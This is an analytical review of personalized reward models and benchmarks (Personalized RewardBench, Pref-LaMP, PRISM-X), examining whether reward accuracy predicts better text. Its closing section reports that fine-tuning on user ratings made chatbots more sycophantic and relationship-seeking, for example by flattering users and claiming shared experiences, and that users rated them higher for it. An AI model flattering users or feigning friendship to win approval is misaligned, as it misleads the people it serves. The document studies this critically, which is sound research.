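Five annotators divided up the pairs and rated every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Where they found a problem, Gemini rewrote the answer using their criticism. It did this for 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second, and a final checker then approved all the answers. The table shows the range of average ratings across the benchmark's three topic areas.

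| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |
| Fit with the criteria | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |

The last row confirms that Gemini followed its instructions. It doesn't show that the users would have preferred the chosen answers, because the annotators were strangers who applied the criteria they were given.

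### Differences other than personal fit

In Ma and colleagues' own ratings, rejected answers scored lower than chosen ones on every general quality, and 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness. These ratings don't quite support their conclusion that the answers in a pair are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. The gaps in quality are small next to the gap in fit, but a reward model only has to rank one answer above the other, and a small difference in quality can be enough for that.

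The reward models' results also suggest that the paired answers differ in general quality. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72.4% to 75.9% of cases, depending on the topic, which is about halfway between random guessing and a perfect score. Ma and colleagues withheld the users' earlier posts in this test because most reward models can't make good use of them. A model can't personalize without information about the user, so its score measures how often the better answer is recognizable without that information. Ma and colleagues nevertheless treat the maximum of 75.94% as evidence that even the best reward models struggle with personalization.

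They reply that personal criteria partly overlap with what people want in general. They use the doctoral student as an example, since talking openly to a supervisor is ordinary professional advice. When they gave Gemini the criteria, it chose correctly in 98% to 99% of cases, and they attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to truly personal preferences. However, this gap measures the value of knowing the criteria, which is different from knowing the person. Even a close friend might not guess that the student wanted a comparison of methodologies.

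Ma and colleagues also checked whether style could reveal the right answer. A simple classifier using only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time, and one using features such as length and punctuation did about as well. Ma and colleagues consider this too low for a reliable shortcut, though it is clearly better than chance. In a stronger test, another language model paraphrased all the answers, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. So the models probably don't depend on exact wording. But paraphrasing doesn't remove clues in the content, such as an answer ignoring the question.

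A more direct measure of personalization is how much a model improves when it is given the user's profile. Ma and colleagues tested this with five fine-tuned methods in three topic areas. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, profiles helped in 12 of 15 cases, usually by less than 5 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, they often made results worse, and the most accurate method was a pooled model without profiles. The study did not test profiles from the wrong users, a check Chen and colleagues ran with PRISM's sliders.

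### A correlation based on six reward models

Rezk and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a reward model should show that higher accuracy leads to better text. Ma and colleagues tried to show this for their benchmark. They used six reward models to guide a very small language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, with both best-of-N sampling (16 candidates) and reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5 32B then scored the answers against the user's criteria.

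The table shows each model's average accuracy over the three topic areas and its rank by each measure.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Benchmark rank | Best-of-16 rank | Reinforcement learning rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
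| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are $n$ models, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

For best-of-16, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/210, or 0.26. For reinforcement learning, it is 0.37. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts a reward model's performance in practice.

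Six models are far too few to support this. A random ranking of six models would reach a correlation of at least 0.26 about 33% of the time and at least 0.37 about 25% of the time. The correlation would need to be about 0.83 to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. The results also depend heavily on which models are included. The correlations would rise to 0.70 and 0.90 without InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but second in both practical tests, and fall to −0.30 and −0.10 without InternLM2 7B.

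Ma and colleagues respond that each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs per topic and is precise to about 3 points. So they measured each model's accuracy well, but the correlation still has a sample size of six. The 3-point margin also leaves the order of the models in the middle of the table uncertain.

They also report normalized discounted cumulative gain, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It was 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for reinforcement learning. These scores are less impressive than they look, because under their formula any ranking of six models that puts the right one first scores at least 0.90. A random ranking has a one in six chance of doing that.

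Ma and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, and some of the models got worse. With InternLM2 20B as the reward model, the average score fell from 0.12 and 0.14 to below 0.01 in two of the three topic areas. The ranking may partly reflect how well each reward model works in training without the penalty.

### The same criteria at every stage

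Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because the benchmark is circular. The criteria determined how Gemini wrote the answers, how the annotators rated them and how the judge scored the text in the practical tests. If the criteria misrepresent what users want, all three stages will share the error and their results will still agree.

This also makes the comparison with PersonalRewardBench unfair. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on its two parts correlated only 0.03 to 0.14 with performance in the practical tests. But those tests used LaMP-QA's questions and scored the answers by LaMP-QA's criteria. For a fair comparison, people like those in PersonalRewardBench would also need to rate answers to their own questions.

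Ma and colleagues report that the judge favoured the same answer as the annotators in 97.5% of the 2,830 pairs, but the answers in those pairs were written to differ as much as possible on the criteria. Salemi and Zamani tested a judge of the same type on 100 pairs of ordinary answers, and it agreed with people's choices 73% of the time. The 73% figure is more relevant to best-of-16, where the candidates all come from one model with the same prompt.

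Other personalization research also relies on these criteria. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) uses the judge's scores on them as the training reward, and *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) runs all its experiments on LaMP-QA. When Salemi and Zamani gave the language model the real criteria before it wrote its answers, its scores rose by 155% to 208%. A system that learns to predict the criteria will therefore score higher on the benchmark, whether or not the askers would notice a difference.

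*P-GenRM* uses LaMP-QA to test whether its reward model works for new users. Three language models scored answers from six systems against the benchmark's written criteria, and the test measures how closely each reward model's ranking of the systems matches the ranking from those scores. The personalized model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general model with 235 billion. The correlations in each topic area are consistent with a single ranking of six systems. If each area does have only one ranking, the difference between the averages is the smallest possible, equivalent to swapping two neighbouring systems in one of the three rankings.

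### Interpreting a high score

A high score on PersonalRewardBench is evidence that a model can predict how people rate responses in difficult pairs. The model must also beat a pooled model of the same design by more than the margin of error to show that it has learned individual tastes. Even then, a model gets credit for correctly predicting Dorota's clicks on full solutions, whether or not those solutions help her on her exam.

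*Personalized RewardBench* could treat Dorota's case differently. Suppose she posts a question about calculating a child's dose and explains that she wants to understand the method before an exam. The criteria would then include the method, and the benchmark would favour an answer that teaches it. That answer might serve her better than one chosen to match her Tuesday-night clicks. But a high score would show only that the model ranks answers higher when they cover what she asked for, which it might be able to do from the question alone. The score would suggest that the model had learned something about her only if it improved when the model was given her earlier posts.

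A direct test of the criteria would be to show people both answers to their own questions and let them choose. If they picked the answer that meets their criteria, the criteria would at least predict response ratings. Other people with the same question should also choose between the two answers. If these people picked that answer just as often, the criteria would be measuring general quality and not personal fit.

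## Whether accurate reward models produce better text

Users see the text that a language model writes with a reward model's help, not the reward model's rankings. In a December 2025 paper, Rezk and colleagues compared several personalized reward models. They measured how accurately each one ranked existing answers, then used it to guide a language model and examined the resulting text.

### Guided decoding and three measures

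Rezk and colleagues used guided decoding, which picks each token by adding $\lambda$ times its reward to its log probability under the language model.

Suppose Dorota's assistant has written "To find the dose,". The language model gives a probability of 0.6 to "what", which would open a hint, and 0.3 to "divide", which would open a solution. Their logarithms are −0.51 and −1.20. A reward model fitted to her clicks scores "what" 0.2 and "divide" 0.9. Each word's total is its log probability plus $\lambda$ times its reward score. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are −0.41 and −0.75, and Dorota gets a hint. With $\lambda = 2$, they are −0.11 and 0.60, and she gets the solution.

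Most reward models learn from complete answers, but here they have to judge fragments of a few words. A model may do the first well and the second badly. Rezk and colleagues therefore used three measures:

- Reward-model accuracy is the usual pairwise accuracy on complete answers.
- Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the combined score, from the language model and the reward together, favours the answer the user preferred. ("Policy" is the technical term for the language model that the reward steers.) It still uses existing answers.
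- Similarity to the user's own writing compares newly generated text with what the user wrote for the same task.

### Accuracy and policy accuracy

The first two measures need only people's choices. Rezk and colleagues calculated them on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and on PRISM. They trained on one group of users and tested on 31 other users for TL;DR and 139 for PRISM.

They compared reward model accuracy and policy accuracy with Kendall's tau, which is the share of method pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR, depending on the size of the language model, and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. At a tau of 0.31, the method with the more accurate reward model also has the higher policy accuracy in about 65% of pairs, compared with 54% at a tau of 0.08.

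The data from Rezk and colleagues support a milder conclusion than their claim that accuracy "fails catastrophically" as a way of choosing a reward model. Each correlation comes from about eight methods, so its standard error is nearly 0.3, and the true relationship could be absent or moderately strong. Tau also weights all methods equally, whereas a developer wants only the best one. On TL;DR, LoRe, which gives each user a weighted mix of shared base rewards, was the most accurate reward model that could guide decoding. It also had the highest policy accuracy, 81%, at least 18 percentage points ahead of the other guided methods. On PRISM, the most accurate reward model had a policy accuracy within two percentage points of the highest at every size of language model.

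That model, which was pooled, had a reward-model accuracy of 77.9% on PRISM, while the personalized models scored between 52.8% and 74.3%. These figures use only 139 pairs, one per user, because policy accuracy took a lot of computation. On the full test, the pooled model scored 64.5%, close to the 65.8% of Chen and colleagues' pooled model. The best personalized model, Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorization (PReF), scored 62.7%. The pooled model's fall from 77.9% to 64.5% is larger than chance would normally produce with so few pairs, so the 139 pairs were probably easier than the rest.

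Although one pooled model led, a second, which averaged the reward over all tokens instead of reading it from the last one, reached only 59.2% on the full test, below four of the personalized models. The design of the model mattered at least as much as personalization. The data mattered too. Shenfeld and colleagues had tested PReF on simulated choices, while Rezk and colleagues used real choices by PRISM's participants.

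### Pref-LaMP

For the third measure, Rezk and colleagues needed text that users had written themselves. They built Pref-LaMP from a task in LaMP, an older personalization benchmark, in which a system writes a title for a research paper based on its abstract. The "chosen" answer is the researcher's own title, and the "rejected" answer is the title of another researcher's paper with a similar abstract. They first tried using titles written by a language model as the rejected answers, but simple classifiers could spot these without learning anything about preferences.

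Each reward model ranked such pairs, then guided a language model as it wrote new titles. The table shows results with Qwen2.5 7B, the largest language model in the experiment. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a new title shares with the researcher's own, from 0 to 100. The win rate is the share of cases in which a reward model scored the text it had guided above the text the language model wrote without guidance.

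| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | Self-scored win rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled, last token | 85.0% | 69.1% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| Pooled, average over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| GenARM (pooled, trained to score each token) | 83.9% | 72.1% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 66.5% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
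| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 48.9 |

The first pooled model was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRe, but the two produced titles equally close to the researchers' own. PReF's rankings were barely better than chance, yet its titles were nearly as close. The model with the highest policy accuracy produced worse titles than the language model wrote unaided. Across all methods and sizes of language model, Kendall's tau between reward-model accuracy and ROUGE-1 was between −0.11 and −0.15, which is compatible with no relationship.

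The win rates are misleading because they are circular. Guided decoding picks tokens that raise the reward model's score, so the same model will usually score the result highly, whether or not a person would like it. GenARM scored its own titles higher in 99.8% of cases, although they were slightly less similar to the researchers' titles than unguided titles were.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the first pooled model, LoRe and a third method with 67.3% accuracy all had suspiciously identical ROUGE scores of 45.47. Reward models this different should have produced more varied scores if they had much influence on the text. The weight $\lambda$ may have been too low for the reward to matter, or the language model may have assigned its top token too high a probability for the reward to change the choice. In either case, the experiment is weak evidence about how much accuracy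 matters, and the half-point gain over no guidance may come from the decoding procedure. Running the same procedure with $\lambda$ set to zero would show whether it does.

The low scores of VPL and the alternating version of LoRe also need careful interpretation because they varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 14.2 and 8.4 points. This suggests that some runs produced broken text while others produced normal text.

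### Examples instead of a reward model

The best titles in the experiment came from in-context learning, a simpler method that puts examples from the same researcher into the language model's prompt. With eight relevant examples, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.9, about 3 points more than with the best reward model. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points more with examples than with its best reward model. Smaller language models made less use of the examples and did better with reward guidance. Rezk and colleagues recommend examples over reward models for language models of at least 3 billion parameters, which includes practically every current chatbot.

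The advantage may be smaller for stronger models. In *MoF* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored 42.2 on LaMP's title task without examples and 43.4 with one. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the individual's style. Examples show a model what academic titles look like in general, and the most relevant ones come from papers on similar subjects, so their titles may contain words that belong in the new title. Testing with examples from another researcher in the same field would help separate these effects from personal style.

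### Taste or topic

In Pref-LaMP, the rejected title belongs to a different paper, though Rezk and colleagues describe it as relevant to the topic but different in style. Suppose a researcher's abstract describes how to train a search engine on unreliable click data, and the two titles are "Learning to Rank with Noisy Clicks" and "Query Suggestions for Mobile Search". Anyone who has read the abstract can pick the right title without knowing the researcher's taste.

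This explains why pooled models reach 85% and why personalization adds nothing. It may also explain much of the gap between ranking and writing. A language model that has read the abstract rarely proposes an off-topic title, and a reward model that has learned to detect off-topic titles can't help it choose between titles that fit, such as "Learning to Rank with Noisy Clicks" and "Robust Ranking from Click Logs". A fairer test of taste would pair two human-written titles for the same abstract.

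Two other experiments tested reward models on choices between titles for the same abstract. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* had a language model write 64 titles for each abstract, with three of the researcher's past titles in the prompt. Always picking the title most similar to the real one would have improved the result considerably. The best of four general-purpose reward models achieved only 2% of that improvement, and two of the four picked worse titles than simply taking the first candidate.

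In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) trained reward models on the same task to predict a candidate's similarity to the researcher's title. A pooled model selected candidates no better than chance. Its scores were negatively correlated with similarity for 46% of abstracts, compared with 37% when each researcher had a separate model.

Zhang and He then had each researcher's model predict its own uncertainty as well as a score, so that unpredictable examples had less influence on training. Across five writing tasks, this reduced the share of prompts with a negative correlation from 25% to 6%. With 30 candidates per prompt, the new models achieved 51% to 84% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. Better reward models can therefore produce text that is closer to the user's own, at least for the 20 or 30 people per task with the longest histories. But similarity was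 both the training target and the main test, so the value of these gains depends on how much similarity matters.

### What accuracy should be worth

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had already studied the link between accuracy and output for pooled reward models. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the others as imperfect copies, so they could measure exactly how much quality a language model lost when it followed a copy.

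Wen and colleagues found a Kendall's tau between accuracy and quality of 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and 0.47 for reinforcement learning. They call the relationship weak, but it is much stronger than any Rezk and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in the number of random errors in the training data, which probably makes accuracy more informative than it is for models with different designs. Even so, models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

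They also worked out what to expect in an ideal case, where a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. Their formula for accuracy $a$ simplifies to

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true quality. In best-of-N sampling, $\rho$ is also the share of the possible improvement that the reward model achieves.

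| Accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 55% | 16% |
| 65% | 45% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 85% | 89% |

By this calculation, even the 65% accuracy typical of PRISM would be valuable. The 2% improvement that the general-purpose models achieved with the 64 titles corresponds to an accuracy of about 51%. The formula holds only if the accuracy test uses the same kind of candidates that the reward model later chooses from, and Pref-LaMP's ranking test does not.

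The choice of test pairs also mattered in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-N when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. It was most informative for reinforcement learning, which pushes the language model further towards high scores, when the test compared very good answers with middling ones.

The other weak point is the assumption that noise is independent. If a reward model's errors are random, choosing high-scoring text still improves quality on average. But when the model systematically overrates something, such as long answers, stronger optimization produces more of it, and true quality can fall while the score rises. Wen and colleagues saw such falls with some pairs of reward models but not with others of similar accuracy.

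Very low accuracy is still a warning sign. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information appropriately, untrained reward models predicted people's preferences with 43% to 52% accuracy. Using one of them for reinforcement learning made the agent worse. The evidence is weaker at higher accuracies, and *Personalized RewardBench* adds little because its correlation comes from six models.

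### Costs that personal accuracy doesn't reveal

A reward model can also become more accurate for one user while getting worse at judging correctness or safety. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, including a pooled baseline, on three datasets. One synthetic dataset had six simulated users with opposing preferences, and another synthetic dataset used eight existing reward models as users. The third dataset contained choices by the five most active TL;DR annotators.

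Personalization did much better here than on PRISM. When users strongly disagreed, the methods' accuracy differed by up to 36%. Li and colleagues' user-embedding approach did best, beating a separate model for each user by up to 6%. On TL;DR, where a majority vote matched each annotator 81% to 87% of the time, nearly all methods performed about equally well. The simulated users were perfectly consistent and supplied far more data than real users do, so the results show what personalization can achieve under favourable conditions.

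Dong and colleagues then took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. They tested it before and after on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models prefer good answers to bad ones. On the two synthetic datasets, the fine-tuned models predicted their users better, but their scores on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, both stayed about the same.

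Dong and colleagues measured these losses in the reward models' rankings and did not use the models to generate text, so the experiment doesn't show that users would receive unsafe or illogical answers. It does show that a reward model can predict a user's own choices accurately and still be much worse at ranking answers on safety and logic. If a reward model learned from Dorota's clicks to favour neat worked solutions, it might rank a neat solution with a wrong dose above a correct but untidy one. A test on her other clicks would reveal this only if she noticed the error.

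### The user's own writing as ground truth

Comparing generated text with what the user wrote avoids the circularity of self-scored win rates and doesn't rely on an LLM judge. A published title is also closer to a behavioural choice than a click in a study is, because the researcher had to put it on a paper that colleagues would read. But the title is evidence of how someone writes, and using it to judge an AI requires further assumptions.

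Scoring a generated title by its word overlap with the real one assumes that similar wording means similar quality. If the real title is "Learning to Rank with Noisy Clicks", then "Ranking Results from Unreliable Click Data" shares no words with it and would score zero on a simple word count. "Learning to Sleep with Noisy Neighbours" shares four of its six words and would score 67. Rezk and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares meanings, and found much the same pattern. Still, the choice of measure matters for individual titles. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, ROUGE-L and BLEU, which both measure overlapping wording, gave the same candidate the top score for only 31% of abstracts.

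Another assumption is that the user wrote the text. *LongLaMP* (2024), a related benchmark for longer texts, identifies its users from the author lists in a citation database. Research papers often have several authors, so a co-author or supervisor may have chosen the words. If Pref-LaMP links titles to users in a similar way, some of the "personal" style belongs to someone else.

The largest assumption is that people want an AI to write as they do. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants routine emails in their own voice, but much less so for someone who asks for help because they are unhappy with their own writing. If Dorota's handover notes ramble, an assistant that imitates them will score well on similarity but be of little use to her or the next nurse. When she asks about drug doses, the assistant has none of her writing to imitate, because she is asking for something she can't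 yet write.

Researchers could test the measure by showing people several titles for their own new paper, including their own draft, and asking which they would publish. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* leaves a human study of style to future work. For conversations, which have no reference text, PRISM-X asked people to try models trained on their own ratings.

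## PRISM-X, where people tried models trained on their own ratings

Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, nearly two years after the participants had rated chatbot answers, and 530 people from 52 countries returned. The researchers had used PRISM's ratings to train language models, one of which adapted to each participant. In the new experiment, PRISM-X, published in May 2026, participants talked to these models without knowing which one they were using. PRISM-X tests whether a person likes what a model writes after learning from their ratings, which a test of pairwise accuracy does not.

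### The four models and the procedure

Each participant compared four models, all instructed to keep their answers to about 50 words.

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Meta. It had no information about the participant.
- The pooled model was the same model after fine-tuning on PRISM's comparisons. Training raised the probability of the answers people had chosen relative to those they had rejected, without using the identity of the person who chose.
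- The personalized model learned from the same comparisons but also used each person's identity. Kirk and colleagues trained it with P-DPO, the method from Li and colleagues.
- The prompted model had no training on PRISM's ratings. Its prompt contained a description of the participant.

P-DPO learns ten vectors for each participant, which the language model processes like ten extra words at the start of the prompt. In the version used for PRISM-X, each person's vectors are a weighted mix of ten shared sets, so the model stores only ten weights per person. Half of the training signal comes from these personal vectors and half from a generic set that teaches the model what people like in general.

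Participants had four conversations: one about anything they liked, one about their emotional wellbeing, one about their values and one about something controversial. Each time, they wrote an opening message, read one answer from each of four models and picked their favourite. They then had two minutes to chat with all four at once. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

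### What personal training added

| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating compared with base | Weekly bid compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the base model, even in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which their training did not cover. But the pooled model achieved three quarters of the personalized model's rating gain without using anyone's identity. Personal training added another 1.46 points (95% interval about 0.1 to 2.8). For comparison, a participant's ratings of different conversations typically varied by about 22 points for reasons other than the model or the topic.

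Between these two models, people chose the personalized model's first answer about 53% of the time. After the full conversation, they ranked the personalized model higher 51% of the time, which is compatible with no difference.

Technical errors make the 1.46 points less certain. In about 6.7% of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of an answer at least once, and the pooled model had the most errors. An error on the first answer lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for errors statistically in their main analysis, then repeated it without the affected data. The advantage of fine-tuning over the base model held in every check, but the difference between the two fine-tuned models was less robust.

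| Analysis of ratings | Pooled over base | Personalized over base | Gain from personal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 4.33 | 5.78 | 1.46 |
| Without conversations that had an error | 5.33 | 6.23 | 0.90 |
| Without comparisons in which any model had an error | 5.55 | 6.23 | 0.68 |
| Without participants who saw any error | 5.79 | 6.20 | 0.41 |
| Main analysis, with length held constant | 2.54 | 3.26 | 0.72 |

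Personal training probably helped a little. The standard error of the gain in the main analysis is about 0.7, and if it is similar in the other rows, none of the gains in those rows can be distinguished from zero. First choices are more consistent evidence. People were at least 11% more likely to choose the personalized answer than the pooled one in all five versions of the analysis, although the difference was only borderline significant in the main one.

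The last row matters because the fine-tuned models wrote longer answers. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that an answer was the favourite by 1.57. With length held constant, the personalized model still beat the base model, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal training has benefits beyond longer text. But the pooled model also kept much of its lead over the base model, so the evidence for personal training is the personalized model's 0.72-point lead over the pooled model, not its 3.26-point lead over the base model.

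Holding length constant may also remove some real improvement, because longer answers can be more informative.

Personal training may have added so little for several reasons besides PRISM's short histories and the short answers. Ten weights can't describe anyone's taste in much detail, and tastes may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues add that the pooled model had learned from the participants' own ratings along with everyone else's, so it may already have suited them.

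The small gain may not come from information about the individual. P-DPO also changes how the model trains, which could itself improve the answers. A fifth model that used another participant's weights would have separated the two effects. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they randomly reassigned PRISM's slider profiles.

Participants were also poor at recognizing personalization. Kirk and colleagues asked them which opening answer felt most personalized, and 79.4% of the time they chose the one they liked most. They picked the pooled model's answer almost as often as the personalized model's, and the prompted model's least often, even though its prompt described them. Users who say an assistant "feels personalized" may mostly mean that they like it.

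### Ratings, bids and messages from the same person

Kirk and colleagues collected the bids with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which economists designed to make honesty the best strategy. A participant names the highest weekly price they would pay for each model. The system picks one model at random and compares the bid for it with a price set independently of the bid. If the bid is at least as high, the participant gets the subscription at that price. Otherwise, they get no subscription and pay nothing.

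Suppose a subscription is worth $5 a week to Dorota. If she bids $3 and the price turns out to be $4, she misses a purchase that would have left her $1 better off. If she bids $7 and the price is $6, she has to pay $6 for something worth $5 to her. Bidding $5 avoids both mistakes, whatever the price.

This reasoning works only if a sale can happen. When nobody will have to pay, people lose nothing by bidding too high or too low. In PRISM-X no participant could buy a subscription, so Kirk and colleagues call the bids hypothetical. However, the instructions described the sale as real, and participants learned the truth only afterwards. Only those who believed the instructions had a reason to bid honestly.

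Some participants also misunderstood the rules. Before bidding, everyone answered two practice questions about how much a bidder would pay, and people bid about 50 cents less for each question they got right. This didn't change how the models ranked.

The average bid was $2.96, and 18% of bids were zero. If people overstated their bids by 21%, as they typically do for consumer products, the personalized model's premium over the base model would fall from 43 to about 36 cents a week, and its premium over the pooled model from 10 to about 8. The models' order would stay the same as long as people overstated their bids by the same percentage for each one. The 10-cent premium was only borderline significant even before this adjustment.

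Each person supplied several measures, so Kirk and colleagues could check how often two measures from the same person ranked the same model first. Unrelated measures would agree about 25% of the time.

| Measures compared | Same model first |
|---|---|
| Ratings and hypothetical bids | 72.3% |
| Ratings and rankings | 68.8% |
| Explicit judgments and behaviour during the chat | about 30% to 39% |

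The high agreement between ratings and bids shows mainly that people are fairly consistent when they report the same opinion in points and in dollars. People gave both in the same sitting, about the same four conversations, by moving sliders. Someone who has just given one model 80 points and another 60 will probably bid more for the first. The agreement therefore doesn't show that ratings predict what people would pay.

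Even so, people's ratings and rankings gave different favourites in nearly a third of cases, although they were made only minutes apart. This check is more lenient than test-retest agreement, because people had little time to forget the conversation or change their minds. They would presumably agree with themselves less often if they judged the same conversations again a week later.

PRISM-X measured behaviour by recording which model each participant wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each model. People were somewhat more likely to write first to the personalized model than to the base model, and wrote it about 13 more characters, compared with a typical 180 per conversation. The prompted model got as much attention as the base model, although people liked it less than the base model.

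The low agreement of 30% to 39% could mean that people's explicit judgments miss something, but the behaviour is hard to interpret. A participant might write to a model because its answer was interesting, because it asked a question, or because it was wrong and needed correcting. Participants also had only two minutes for four conversations, which makes the amount of text a noisy signal. They had nothing at stake, unlike someone choosing whether to cancel a subscription. Kirk and colleagues recommend that future studies use real stakes.

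### Old statements and weak prompts

After the conversations, Kirk and colleagues showed each participant what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Of the 530 participants, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, although their experience with AI had changed considerably. The share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%.

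People easily agree with their own words, especially general ones like "be honest and polite". A stricter test would have asked them to write a new statement before seeing the old one. When participants could edit their statements, 47% did. Most changes were small, but some people added exceptions or dropped a rule. The only theme that clearly became more common was personalized guidance, which rose from 42% of the original statements to 50% of the revised ones.

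People rated the prompted model 3.61 points below the base model. If their statements were still accurate, a model given them might be expected to do better than the base model. But the prompted model was four models, which combined two sizes of Llama (8 and 70 billion parameters) with two kinds of prompt. One prompt contained only demographic details such as age and education. The other also contained the participant's statement and a summary of their past choices written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

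The statements don't appear to have caused the low ratings, because the prompts without them did no better. With the size of the model held constant, the demographic prompt scored 0.9 points lower than the full one, well within the margin of error. (A footnote in the paper gives average ratings of 52 and 59 for the two prompts, which is hard to reconcile with this regression.)

The larger model's ratings were 6 points lower than the smaller one's, so small model size doesn't explain the result either, at least not in a simple way. The smaller Llama averaged about 58 with a full profile and about 59 without one, as the base model. Most of the drop in ratings therefore came from the 70-billion-parameter versions. Nobody in the experiment tried that larger model without a profile, so it's unclear whether the profile hurt its ratings or people simply liked its answers less.

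Length explains much of the penalty. With length held constant, people were as likely to rank the prompted model first as the base model, and the prompted model's rating deficit shrank to about 2 points. The profiles may have caused some of the prompted model's brevity. In the paper's example, GPT-4o describes a man as favouring "informative and concise" answers, which could lead a model with a 50-word limit to write even less.

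That example also shows that some statements contain little about what the user wants from an AI. The text labelled as the man's own preferences is about the value of teamwork and never mentions AI. GPT-4o still inferred that he expects well-structured answers without slang, which many other users would want too.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence against stated preferences. To isolate their value, the same model would need to answer with the person's own statement, with someone else's, and with none, keeping its answers equally long. Kirk and colleagues accept that they did not optimize their prompts and that prompting probably works better with the strongest models. Most people's custom instructions go to those models.

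Participants were most comfortable with the methods that gave them control. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, personalization based on written preferences scored about 76, on ratings 73, on the full chat history 64, and on tracking facial expressions or eye movements 36. These scores show which data people are willing to share, but not whether that data improves the answers.

### The traits that training increased

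To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. The other two were specificity and willingness to take a position.

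PRISM-X then estimated how strongly each trait was associated with higher ratings when the other traits and length stayed the same. Multiplying the two results gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed to the fine-tuned models' appeal.

| Feature | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Approximate contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 points |
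| Length (in hundreds of characters) | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 points |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 points |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 points |
| Taking a position | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 points |

These add up to about 6 of the nearly 7 points by which the two fine-tuned models beat the other two on average. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking account for a little under 2 points. Participants seem to have liked the fine-tuned models mainly for their longer, more specific answers, and partly for their flattery and friendliness.

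The contributions depend on the assumption that the traits caused the higher ratings. But a participant who enjoys a model may be warmer towards it and get warmer replies, so in a conversation, liking the model can also affect its traits. First answers are less ambiguous because the participant has not yet reacted to anything. More sycophantic first answers were also more popular, with odds about 10% higher for each additional point of sycophancy. Relationship-seeking had a weaker association with popularity, at the edge of significance.

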